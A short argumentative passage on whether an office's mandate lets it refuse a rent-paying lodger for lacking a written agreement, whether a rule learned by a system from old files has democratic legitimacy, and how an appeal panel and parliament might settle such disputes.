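A rule of evidence helps the office find out whether someone pays rent. The mandate allows the office to refuse the woman for lack of a written agreement if it doubts her bank statements, because two friends could have invented the rent. But if the statements have satisfied the office that she pays 300 pounds a month, refusing her for lack of an agreement adds a qualification that parliament never set, which the mandate doesn't cover.

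The mandate is weaker still when a system has learned such a rule from old files, because no voter, minister or official chose it. The mandate also gives no say to applicants who can't vote, such as many foreign residents.

The objection does show that a panel shouldn't have the last word on the law. It could instead have the right to propose a change and get a public answer with reasons. If the panel and the policy team still disagreed about whether lodgers need a written agreement, the question should go to parliament, because the team says its authority comes from there.
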